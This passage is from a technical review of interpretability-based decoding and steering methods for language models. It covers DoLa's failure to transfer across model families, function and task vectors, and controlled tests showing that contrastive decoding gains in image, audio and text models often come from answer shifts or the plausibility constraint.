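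The faulty scoring would also have made DoLa seem to transfer. Without the softmax, MC2 was between 0.60 and 0.65 in all seven of the smaller models. OLMo's score, for example, appeared to rise from 0.40 to 0.61. With the softmax, it stayed at 0.40, and only Llama 7B and Pythia kept a large gain. The same scoring probably explains the TruthfulQA gains that Chuang and colleagues reported for MPT-7B, so those gains need a corrected rerun before they count as evidence of transfer.

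How much of the original gain was real depends on the cut-off. Chuang and colleagues reported that MC2 in Llama 7B rose from 0.41 to 0.64. With corrected scoring and a cut-off of 0, MC2 is 0.52, so about half of the reported rise came from the scoring. The original experiments used a cut-off of 0.1, at which the corrected MC2 is only 0.44 and MC1 is 0.255, against a baseline of 0.257. A cut-off of 0 does no obvious harm when scoring finished answers, but it would be a poor choice for generating text because it would let in nonsense tokens like "NetMessage".

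The formula that Da Silva and colleagues print applies the cut-off to the early layer's probabilities, whereas DoLa applies it to the final layer's. This is probably a misprint, but if their code did the same, their results at cut-offs above 0 do not test DoLa as Chuang and colleagues designed it.

Some of the original evidence still holds. On FACTOR, the corrected method raised Llama 7B from 58% to 63%, with the cut-off and the same half of the layers that Chuang and colleagues had chosen. The scoring error also doesn't affect text that the model writes itself, because the softmax subtracts the same quantity from every candidate token, which leaves their order and the model's choice unchanged. Chuang and colleagues reported that the share of LLaMA-7B's written answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8%, and that LLaMA-65B went from 51.2% to 54.0% on the GSM8K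 math problems. Da Silva and colleagues did not repeat the written TruthfulQA test, because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 models that judged the answers. It is still unknown whether those gains extend to other families.

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format had a separate flaw that could have let models score well without knowing the answers. Its creators built a corrected version, and *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models score very similarly on both, so the flaw probably does not affect the comparison.

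### Why DoLa might fail

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa's assumption that correct answers emerge gradually in the later layers. Like DoLa, they used the logit lens, which reads next-token probabilities after each layer. On TruthfulQA questions, they tracked the probabilities of the correct answer, the incorrect answer and the top-ranked token. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and began to rise at the same layer. Subtracting the predictions of such an early layer, as DoLa does, therefore doesn't help distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one.

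This would explain why DoLa had almost no effect on some models. If an early layer gives every token roughly the same probability, subtracting that layer's log-probabilities changes almost nothing after the softmax. With the cut-off at 0, Mistral's and OLMo's MC1 scores under DoLa matched their baselines to four decimal places. On FACTOR, Mistral scored 76% regardless of which block of layers was used for the contrast.

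The explanation fits the other models much less well. Llama 7B and Pythia show the same simultaneous rise, yet both gained on TruthfulQA. An uninformative early layer also doesn't explain why Qwen 2's scores fell. On FACTOR, Qwen 2 7B scored 68% when the contrast came from the lower half of its layers and 50% when it came from the upper half. Its upper layers evidently carry information, and subtracting them may remove some of the model's information about the right answer. The late rise is therefore a real pattern and a plausible cause of the null results, but it does not distinguish the models that gained from those that did not.

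Da Silva and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer changes the residual stream. They defined a quantity called apathy, where r is the existing stream and h is the vector that a component adds to it:

A(r, h) = (1 + cos(r, h)) · (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

Apathy is high when the stream is much longer than the addition and points in a similar direction, so the addition makes little difference. Apathy starts to climb at different layers in different models, and this seems to be where the answer tokens start to rise. That supports the view that families settle on their predictions at different depths. But Da Silva and colleagues did not test whether apathy predicts where DoLa helps.

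They then looked for a cause in training. Many recent developers add a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, with a much lower learning rate, and this might have pushed the rise towards the last layers. OLMo's developers publish checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to four of them, saved after 20 billion tokens, after 100 billion tokens, at the end of the first stage (2.7 trillion tokens), and at the end of training. The simultaneous late rise was present by 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage began. This counts against the two-stage explanation, although one model cannot rule it out for the others. Repeating the check on Pythia would help, because it also has public checkpoints and did respond to DoLa on TruthfulQA.

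Da Silva and colleagues also found no architectural pattern that matched the failures. They compared the number of layers and attention heads, the width of the residual stream, vocabulary size, the type of attention, activation functions and context length. In their table, Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same number of layers and heads, the same widths and the same vocabulary size. The main differences listed are that Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens instead of one and doubled its context length. DoLa raised MC1 by six points in Llama 7B but by less than half a point in Llama 2 7B. The features that the two models share cannot explain that difference, which points to training.

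Gemma 2 9B was the only model whose top token had a probability near 1 in the early layers under the logit lens. In the other models, no token dominated yet at that depth. Da Silva and colleagues mention Google's use of distillation to train Gemma as a possible reason. However, Gemma also differs in its activation function and its very large vocabulary, and it was not among the ten models in the DoLa test. The result therefore shows that early layers can behave very differently between families, but not that distillation makes DoLa fail.

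The remaining explanation is the amount and kind of training data, which Da Silva and colleagues raise only as speculation. Their figures offer slight support, since Pythia and Llama 7B, the two models that gained on TruthfulQA, were trained on the fewest tokens of the nine models with known counts. If training on more tokens does weaken DoLa, it does not seem to do so by creating the late rise, because OLMo showed that pattern after a third as many tokens as Pythia was trained on in total. But only two of the ten models gained, and the models differ in data, optimisation and age, so almost any property of older models would fit the results equally well.

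### Function vectors and task vectors

Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late", although the prompt never states the task. This ability is called in-context learning. A prompt with five examples is called five-shot, and one with no examples is called zero-shot. Both methods compress the examples into a vector and insert it into the residual stream while the model processes a zero-shot prompt. If the vector carries the task, the model should answer "late" after "early:" alone.

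A function vector comes from attention heads, the components in each layer that fetch information from earlier tokens and write it into the stream at the current one. Researchers build and use it as follows:

1. They run the model on many ten-shot prompts for one task and record what each head writes at the last token. The average over prompts gives one vector per head.
2. They shuffle the examples so that the word pairs no longer make sense, and the model loses track of the task. They then insert one head's average at a time and measure how far it restores the probability of the right answer.
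3. They rank the heads by this effect and add up the averages of the top n.
4. They multiply the sum v by a strength λ and add it to the stream at one layer of a zero-shot prompt, so that h becomes h + λ·v.

Researchers can make a task vector without the third step's assumption that a few heads carry most of the task. They run a single five-shot prompt that ends in a dummy question, copy the whole stream at the last token of one layer, and paste it over the stream at the same layer of a zero-shot prompt, so that h becomes v. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that this vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, or roughly one blended example.

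The two methods also differ in how their strength is set. A function vector is added to the residual stream, and one built from only a few heads can be too short to have much effect. A task vector replaces the residual stream and keeps the length the model gave it, so it has no strength to tune.

Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation between English and four other European languages. For each model and task, they divided the accuracy with the vector by the model's five-shot accuracy. The next table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that passed each threshold.

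| Share of five-shot accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default | Function vectors, after search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

### Which failures did tuning repair?

The default column already includes a search over layers, but it fixes the strength at 1 and allows only two head counts, 2 and 16 in models of up to 14 billion weights and 2 and 64 in larger ones. The full search tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. At the 90% threshold, 20 of every 100 model-task pairs worked with settings close to the original ones. Another 32 worked only after retuning, so the original settings did not transfer to them. The remaining 48 missed the threshold at every setting, so the recipe itself did not transfer to them, at least within the range that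 Da Silva and colleagues searched. Of these, 24 did not recover even half of the five-shot accuracy.

The capital-cities task shows that a setting carried over from one model can be misleading in another. GPT-J, one of the models the inventors of function vectors used, came close to its best result with the top two of its 448 heads. Mistral v0.3 7B showed almost no effect until the vector included 128 of its 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. A researcher who kept a setting of 16 heads from GPT-J would have concluded that function vectors fail in Mistral. Function vectors did work in Mistral, but a vector that needs half of all the heads does not fit the idea that a few heads carry the task.

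Results also varied by task. Translation into English and the word and fact tasks worked with few heads, whereas translation out of English needed 64 or 128 heads and still went poorly in many models. Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer varied widely between models and tasks, although *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes function vectors as tending to emerge in the middle layers. In some models no layer worked. Task vectors often did very well at one layer and badly on average, so choosing a slightly wrong layer could make them much less effective.

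Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights, but results among smaller models were mixed. They recovered most tasks in GPT-J and failed on many in Qwen 2 7B. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in their base versions, especially with many heads, while task vectors mostly worked the same or worse. The comparison therefore doesn't show that post-training makes models easier or harder to steer in general.

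These percentages are less exact than they look, because each function-vector score is based on only 50 word pairs. If a model gets 40 of the 50 right with five examples, the 90% threshold is 36 right answers, only four fewer, and the standard error of such a score is about three answers. The best-case tuning also biases the scores upward. In a 32-layer model, the full search covers 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and head count, and Da Silva and colleagues chose the one that scored best on the test pairs themselves. Some of the chosen combinations will have scored best partly by chance, so part of the rise from 20% to 52% may not hold up on new words. The task-vector search covered only 32 options in the same model, which makes the gap between 52% and 35% hard to interpret.

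Both of these choices make success more likely, as does building function vectors from ten examples and then judging them against five-shot accuracy. The finding that many pairs still failed is therefore more reliable than any particular figure in the table.

Da Silva and colleagues needed access to activations, so they could test only open models, the newest of which date from late 2024. None is a reasoning model, and the tasks require answers of only about one word. The results show that the methods can fail across model families, but not how often they fail on current models or for behaviours such as refusal.

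### Later tests

More recent results for DoLa are mostly unfavourable. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), DoLa did not improve the pass@16 score of QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. Pass@16 counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The paper suggests a reason similar to the one Da Silva and colleagues gave, which is that QwQ's uncertainty about the next token changes unevenly across layers, dropping sharply early on, then rising a little and fluctuating. But the other three decoding methods tested, including the paper's own, also failed to raise this score, so the cause may have nothing to do with DoLa. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports inconsistent and occasionally harmful effects on audio models, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found almost no net benefit from contrasting layers on confidently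 wrong answers.

DoLa's reputation has changed little. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still introduces it as a way to enhance factual knowledge. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as improving factuality without further training, and proposes a new way to choose the early layer. Better layer selection could help in a model like Qwen 2 7B, where the choice made a large difference on FACTOR, but it would help little in Mistral or OLMo, where every block gave nearly the same result.

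In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) partially replicated the work on function vectors and task vectors in newer families. They tested Gemma 3 base models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. They chose the best layer on 50 development questions and measured accuracy on the rest, usually more than 400, which avoids the selection bias in the earlier study. However, they set a lower bar, counting a task as hard to transfer if the task vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model reached with 32 examples.

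By that measure, task vectors worked on 12 of 14 simple tasks in Gemma 3. The two exceptions were counting the colours or fruits in a short list. Qwen 3 had four exceptions, including English-to-French translation and picking the first word from a list of five. The translation result fits the earlier difficulty with translating out of English, while the first-word task worked in Gemma 3. Task vectors therefore worked on most tasks in both families, but not on the same ones.

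Function vectors split the two families more sharply. They worked in Qwen 3, but Li, Campbell and colleagues could not get them to work at all in Gemma 3. They suspect the cause is Gemma's normalisation and the growing length of its residual stream, which may require a stronger vector at later layers. Task vectors worked in the same Gemma models, which fits this explanation because a task vector replaces the residual stream and so cannot be too short relative to it. In the earlier study, function vectors had also done especially badly in Gemma 2 27B, even though that study tried strengths up to 64 times normal. A similar search in Gemma 3 would show whether function vectors fail there because they are too weak or because the method does not suit the model.

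## Controlled tests of contrastive decoding

The subtraction, the plausibility constraint and the choice between greedy decoding and sampling can each change a model's benchmark score under contrastive decoding, so an improved score alone does not show which part helped. Controlled tests isolate a part's effect by removing it or replacing it with something that carries no useful information. Most such tests use models that take an image or a sound recording along with text. With these models, researchers can build the amateur by running the same model again with the image or recording damaged or removed.

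### Image models and the shift towards "yes"

Models that process images sometimes describe objects that are not there, which researchers call object hallucination. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is meant to prevent this by using the same model with a noisy image as the amateur. With little visual information, the amateur should rely on learned associations, such as forks appearing next to plates, and subtracting its logits should remove the influence of those associations. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) gives the amateur a misleading instruction instead. Self-introspective decoding (SID) gives it only the parts of the image that received the least attention in an early layer. All three methods normally include the plausibility constraint.

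Much of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for exactly half of them. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) compared VCD with two sham methods that use no amateur. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the model gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. Neither gives the model new information about the image. The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets. The absent objects are chosen at random in the random set; in the adversarial set, they are objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

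| Model and question set | No intervention | VCD | "Yes" prompt | Forced "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, random | 87.1 (39.2) | 88.6 (46.4) | 87.6 (40.2) | 89.6 (44.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, random | 86.7 (38.7) | 89.2 (44.4) | 90.2 (45.7) | 90.0 (48.8) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat 7B, random | 85.9 (37.8) | 87.7 (40.6) | 87.3 (41.5) | 88.2 (43.8) |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, adversarial | 83.6 (42.6) | 81.9 (53.1) | 83.7 (44.0) | 83.6 (50.1) |
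| LLaVA-1.5 13B, adversarial | 84.3 (41.0) | 83.8 (49.7) | 84.5 (51.3) | 83.9 (54.9) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat 7B, adversarial | 84.0 (39.7) | 84.5 (43.7) | 84.1 (45.2) | 84.8 (48.4) |

On the random set, all three models answered "yes" too rarely. VCD improved their results, but forcing "yes" answers improved them more. On the adversarial set, VCD lowered the accuracy of both LLaVA models and raised Qwen-VL's by half a point.

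Accuracy hides what happened to hallucination itself. Because half the objects are present, the two numbers in each cell determine how many present objects the model found and how many absent ones it hallucinated:

found = yes-rate + accuracy − 0.5

hallucinated = yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5

For LLaVA-1.5 7B on the random set, VCD raised the share of present objects found from 76.3% to 85.0%. Although VCD is designed to reduce hallucination, it also raised the share of absent objects hallucinated from 2.1% to 7.8%. The score still went up because the model had been missing so many real objects without VCD.

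The same shift lowers the score of a model that already says "yes" too often. Suppose two models each answer ten questions, and each says "yes" when its margin, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", is above zero.

| | Margins, object present | Margins, object absent | Correct | Correct after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 2, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5, −2.5, −3.5, −4, −5 | 8 | 10 |
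| Model B | 5, 4, 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2, −3 | 9 | 8 |

Model B's margins are Model A's plus 2, so the two models separate present from absent objects equally well. Adding 1 to every margin corrects Model A's two misses and gives Model B a second hallucination. Yin and colleagues found a real case like Model B's in questions about GQA, another image collection. On the adversarial set of those questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B said "yes" 54.0% of the time without VCD. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

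VCD pushes answers towards "yes" because the noise it adds to the image hides objects. The amateur, the model given the noisy image, was supposed to hallucinate objects but mostly failed to detect them. It answered "yes" to only 28.2% of questions on the random set, so subtracting its logits mostly lowers the score for "no".

Yin and colleagues concluded that the gains depend on whether the shift brings the answers closer to an even split, but a more even split does not always raise accuracy. On GQA's random set, VCD moved LLaVA-1.5 13B from 45.1% "yes" answers to 49.7%, yet accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.1%. VCD may therefore also worsen the margins on individual questions.

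### Sampling and the plausibility constraint

Many papers on these methods reported gains over a sampling baseline, so the plausibility constraint alone could have raised the score. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers correctly here, while sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The usual cut-off of 0.1 removes "yes", so sampling then always picks "no", as greedy decoding does.

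On GQA's adversarial set, the constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's apparent gain. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 75.1% with plain sampling, 76.3% with the constraint alone and 76.4% with VCD, while greedy decoding reached 80.9%. On the random set from COCO, the image collection used in the first table, the constraint accounts for less than half of the gain. The model scored 83.6% with plain sampling, 85.4% with the constraint alone and 87.8% with VCD. Most of the rest of that gain probably comes from the shift towards "yes".

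*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to image captions, which have no "yes" or "no" to shift. The table gives the percentage of 500 captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image, so lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
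| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding beat both contrastive methods on all three models, but VCD and SID used sampling, which put them at a disadvantage unrelated to the contrast. Constrained sampling is a fairer baseline because it differs from them only in the subtraction. Against that baseline, the subtraction made captions worse in five of the six cases. The exception, SID on LLaVA, improved by 1.6 points, less than the standard error of about two points. Yin and colleagues compared greedy decoding with and without the contrast and also found more hallucination with it. Under VCD, the share of affected captions rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

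Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrastive adjustment in LLaVA with random noise of similar mean and spread. Hallucinations appeared in 51.4% of captions with noise, compared with 57.2% with VCD. In the SID comparison, the figures were 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with SID. The noise that replaced VCD's adjustment had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, too little to reorder most tokens, so that run was close to constrained sampling. The result shows that VCD's adjustment did worse than almost no adjustment, not that noise reduces hallucination.

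### Does the contrast track hallucination?

A useful contrast should reduce the model's preference for "yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. Bendre and colleagues measured this in LLaVA-1.5 7B on 9,000 POPE questions. Without intervention, the model correctly answered "yes" 3,453 times and hallucinated 257 times. For each of these answers, they computed how much the contrast changed the margin.

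The result is summarised as an AUC, which here is the probability that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucination further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 means the contrast does not distinguish the two, and 1 means it always does. VCD scored 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), ICD 0.639 and SID 0.691. VCD moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes".

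A low AUC could mean that the test was too crude to detect a real effect. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial adjustment that lowers "yes" when the object is probably absent, and it scored an AUC of about 0.89 on the same test. VCD probably scored low because the amateur still encodes much of what is in the image. A simple classifier could predict from the amateur's activations whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.777 for VCD and 0.940 for ICD. Information that both runs share largely cancels in the subtraction.

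They also replaced VCD's adjustment on each question with its average, adding a constant 1.23 to the margin. Accuracy was 85.49% with greedy decoding, 85.04% with VCD and 86.48% with the constant. The average shift towards "yes" therefore improved accuracy on these questions, but the variation in VCD's adjustment from question to question more than cancelled the gain. The same variation could explain why LLaVA-1.5 13B lost accuracy on GQA even as its answers became more evenly split.

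The conclusion that the contrast carries no information about hallucination fits VCD well but is too strong for SID. SID raised the margin by 3.11 on average for correct answers and by 1.61 for hallucinations. Bendre and colleagues count this as a failure because both numbers are positive, but subtracting a constant could correct the overall shift and would leave the difference of 1.5 between the two groups. In captions, an overall shift has no effect because only differences between tokens matter. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, SID raised real objects relative to hallucinated ones by 0.70 logits in LLaVA, 0.34 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 in InternVL3. For VCD and ICD, the difference was below 0.1 in either direction in all three models.

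Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *CONCOR*. They gave models 2,000 images, each with a choice of five objects, only one of which was in the image. For each object, they subtracted the amateur's logit from the expert's, before any cut-off, and checked whether the result was higher for the present object than the average for the absent ones. They also tested a fourth method, AvisC, whose amateur receives only the parts of the image that attract unusually high attention. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the percentage of images on which the contrast favoured the right object.

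| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InstructBLIP 7B | InstructBLIP 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 71.1 | 87.2 | 47.2 | 21.8 |
| VCD | 69.2 (41.6) | 85.1 (60.8) | 41.2 (33.9) | 20.6 (40.9) |
| ICD | 77.5 (93.6) | 87.7 (83.3) | 41.7 (42.4) | 12.8 (5.6) |
| SID | 81.5 (74.7) | 93.0 (97.0) | 50.1 (75.1) | 31.6 (88.3) |
| AvisC | 83.1 (98.3) | 91.0 (98.5) | 71.3 (97.2) | 39.8 (92.0) |

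VCD helped none of the four models, while SID and AvisC helped all of them. ICD helped the LLaVA models and hurt the InstructBLIP models, but this difference may come from how ICD was implemented rather than from the model families themselves. The misleading instruction replaced the system prompt in LLaVA, whereas in InstructBLIP it went only to the component that extracts features from the image, and the language model never received it.

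When Chen and colleagues raised the strength α from 1 to 3 on LLaVA-1.5 7B, ICD rose from 77.5% to 83.2% and AvisC from 83.1% to 87.2%, while SID fell from 81.5% to 77.2% and VCD from 69.2% to 63.3%. The percentages in brackets also help explain this difference. More strength helps a contrast that usually points the right way. SID's contrast was wrong on a quarter of the images, and its wrong adjustments were large.

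Chen and colleagues sampled the answers, so these accuracy gains could have arisen only because the contrast made the answers less random. For example, if an amateur gave all five options the same logit, the contrast at α = 1 would double the expert's logits. Accuracy under sampling would then rise, and the contrast would seem to favour the right object whenever the expert already did. On POPE, AvisC raised the share of present objects found from 74.4% to 76.0% and cut hallucinated ones from 8.1% to 7.0%, which Chen and colleagues describe as genuine improvement. But greedy decoding did better in Bendre and colleagues' run of the same model on the same benchmark, finding 76.7% and hallucinating 5.7%. AvisC may still be useful, but showing this would require a comparison under greedy decoding.

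### Audio models and their error profiles

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* avoids this problem by using greedy decoding as its baseline. It tested three models at the same fixed settings on multiple-choice questions about recordings. In the most successful method, audio-aware decoding, the amateur receives the question without the recording. The next table gives accuracy before and after.

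| Model | SAKURA | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69.6 → 82.7 | 67.8 → 71.6 | 45.1 → 54.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 75.0 → 76.1 | 62.1 → 59.2 | 48.1 → 46.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 75.0 → 73.9 | 60.8 → 61.0 |

SAKURA tests whether a model can recognise animals, emotions, languages and a speaker's gender, while MMAU and MMAR require more reasoning. Only Qwen2.5-Omni gained substantially on all three. Audio Flamingo 3 did not, even though it is built on Qwen2.5-7B, so the family of the underlying language model doesn't explain the difference. A second method, which adds noise to the recording instead of removing it, produced a similar ranking of the models. DoLa raised Qwen2.5-Omni's SAKURA score from 69.6% to 76.4% but lowered Audio Flamingo 3's from 74.2% to 67.4%.

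To explain the differences, the researchers sorted each model's wrong answers under greedy decoding into four types:

- **No audio:** the model wrongly states that it received no recording.
- **Reasoned:** it gives specific evidence for a wrong answer.
- **Asserted:** it gives a wrong answer without evidence.
- **Guess or refusal:** it says that it is unsure, or declines to choose.

GPT-4o did the sorting. On Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

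The models responded differently to contrastive decoding mainly because they made different kinds of mistakes. In Qwen2.5-Omni, 30.2% of errors were of the "no audio" type and 35.6% were guesses or refusals. Contrastive decoding corrected 41.2% of the first group and 34.2% of the second, averaged over the two audio methods. In DeSTA2.5-Audio, 80.5% of errors were reasoned, and in Audio Flamingo 3, 99.5% were asserted. Across the three models, contrastive decoding corrected only 17.6% to 23.7% of reasoned and asserted errors.

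These figures can be combined into an expected gain. Let a be the accuracy under greedy decoding, π_i the share of errors of type i, c_i the share of those errors that the contrast corrects, and r the share of correct answers that stay correct:

gain = (1 − a) · Σ_i π_i·c_i − a · (1 − r)

The first term counts corrected errors and the second counts correct answers lost. The table applies the formula to average accuracy over the six test sets (the four parts of SAKURA, plus MMAU and MMAR). The last column shows the actual gain, averaged over the two audio methods.

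| Model | Greedy accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct answers kept | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.2% | 32% | 94.4% | +7 points | +9 points |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 68.3% | 19% | 91.1% | 0 | +1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 72.1% | 18% | 93.8% | 0 | +1 |

Contrastive decoding corrected 19.1% of Qwen2.5-Omni's asserted errors. If all of the model's errors had been of this type, its expected gain would have been only 3 points, so the mix of errors accounts for more than half of its expected gain. Its lower starting accuracy also helped, because it left more errors to correct and fewer correct answers to lose.

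The rates and the gains come from the same answers, so the rough match between the last two columns is not independent evidence. A real test would use these models' rates to predict the gain for a new model. The rates also vary by task. Based on the rates in the table, Audio Flamingo 3 should gain only when its starting accuracy is below about 74%. That fits its small loss on MMAU, where it started at 75.0%, but it should also have gained about 3 points on MMAR, and it did not.

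The benchmark's scoring of refusals also affects the measured improvement. *SAKURA* (Yang, Ho et al., 2025) counts a response as wrong unless it picks exactly one option, while random choice scores 50% on gender and 25% on the other three parts. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-Omni's improvement came from emotion, where accuracy rose from 22.6% to 52.0%, and gender, where it rose from 67.2% to 88.0%. The model had denied hearing the recording, guessed or refused on about 62% of emotion questions. Picking an option at random on those questions would have gained about 16 of the 29 points. The same calculation for gender gives 15 of the 21 points. Much of the improvement could therefore come from getting the model to answer at all, although correction rates above chance suggest that it also used what it heard.

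The amateur's first words support this interpretation. Without the recording, "Hmm" was among Qwen2.5-Omni's ten most likely first tokens in over 80% of cases, and "Sorry" in over 20%. Subtracting the amateur's logits makes such openings less likely. When the contrast changed the first token of a "no audio" answer, 56.0% of the answers became correct, compared with 10.5% when the first token stayed the same. For reasoned errors, the two rates were nearly equal, at 23.6% and 22.6%.

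### How the image and audio results fit together

One explanation that Yin and colleagues gave for the image results, a hidden switch from sampling to greedy decoding, cannot explain Qwen2.5-Omni's gain on audio, because its baseline was already greedy. The plausibility constraint doesn't seem to be responsible either, since the researchers who ran the audio tests list it for the noise method and DoLa but not for audio-aware decoding.

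Their other explanation, a shift in one direction, does apply to audio models. An amateur that cannot see the image clearly tends to answer "no", and an amateur without the recording tends to hesitate or apologise. In both cases, subtraction pushes the model away from the amateur's usual response, which helps if the model gives that response too often. DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 rarely refused, so they had little to gain.

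The shift helps more on the audio tests because they are multiple choice and every question has an answer, so refusing is never right. In POPE, "no" is the right answer to half the questions, so pushing against it corrects some answers and spoils others. A sham control would help here as well, such as prompting Qwen2.5-Omni to always pick an option. If that raised its score as much as contrastive decoding does, the contrast would be unnecessary.

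Outside such tests, refusing is sometimes right. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine image models from six families on questions that the models could not always answer, such as naming a dish from a photograph. VCD declined to answer only 3 times in 21,816 responses, which alone is weak evidence because the prompt did not invite the model to decline. When the prompts for both expert and amateur included such an invitation, the contrast still turned justified refusals into wrong answers. The amateur, which saw a noisy image, usually responded to the invitation more strongly than the expert did, so subtracting the amateur's scores lowered the score for declining.

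Their fix leaves the invitation out of the subtraction. The score is g + α·(c − r), where g is the expert's log-probability with the invitation, c is the expert's without it, and r is the amateur's without it. The invitation then has its full effect at any value of α, which controls only the comparison between the clear and the noisy image.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Contrastive decoding can also make a text model rely more on a supplied document. In context-aware decoding (CAD), the expert has the document in its prompt and the amateur answers from memory. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* that a fixed contrast of this kind overrides correct memory as readily as wrong memory.

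Its value therefore depends on the model. Suppose a method always made a model follow the document instead of its memory. It would gain where only the document is right and lose where only the memory is right, so the net gain is

P(document right) − P(memory right)

An intervention that makes models answer from supplied documents can help a weak model and harm a stronger one. If the documents are right 80% of the time, a model whose memory is right on 50% of questions would gain 30 points, while one whose memory is right on 90% would lose 10. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of facts a model consistently got wrong from memory ranged from 11.1% to 20.3% across four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

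The effect on a single choice follows from the contrastive formula. Let m be the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one when the model answers from memory, and d the same difference when it reads the document. The contrast changes the difference to

(1 + α)·d − α·m

In one of their examples, the question asks for the capital of France and a false document names Lyon. The models answered "Paris" from memory and "Lyon" with the document. If m is 2 and d is −1, contrast at α = 1 gives −4, which favors "Lyon" more strongly. If memory is wrong and the document is right, the signs reverse and the result is +4, but ordinary decoding already gave the right answer at d = 1. The contrast corrects an answer only when the document moves the model toward the right answer but not far enough to produce it. For example, m = −3 and d = −0.5 give +2. The contrast can also turn a right answer into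 a wrong one when memory and document agree. If m = 5 and d = 2, the result is −1, because the document lowered the model's confidence in the right answer.

To measure these cases, Jiang and colleagues first checked what each model answered without a document, then built separate sets of 400 questions for each model. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, with ordinary greedy decoding and with CAD at α = 1.

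| Model | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 21.8 | 4.5 → 0.8 | 64.8 → 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 70.5 | 5.3 → 0.3 | 82.8 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 → 25.8 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 86.0 → 36.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 66.0 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 93.8 → 72.5 |

The middle column fits their argument, but accuracy there had little room to fall because ordinary decoding already followed the false document almost every time. Most of the measured drop in accuracy was on questions where the document was right. The contrast affects every token, including the one that ends the answer, and an answer fails exact match if the model adds or drops a word.

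With α set to 1, CAD failed differently in each family. Llama 3 8B kept writing after it had given the answer, often copying from the document. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too early, so that "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander". Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores and scraps of web pages. Jiang and colleagues attribute these differences to the tokens that are most probable when each model answers from memory. Their version of CAD has no plausibility constraint, and adding one would probably have blocked much of Mistral's nonsense. An α of 1 is also a strong setting. AdaCAD, which reduces the strength when the probabilities with and without the document are similar, stayed much closer to ordinary decoding.

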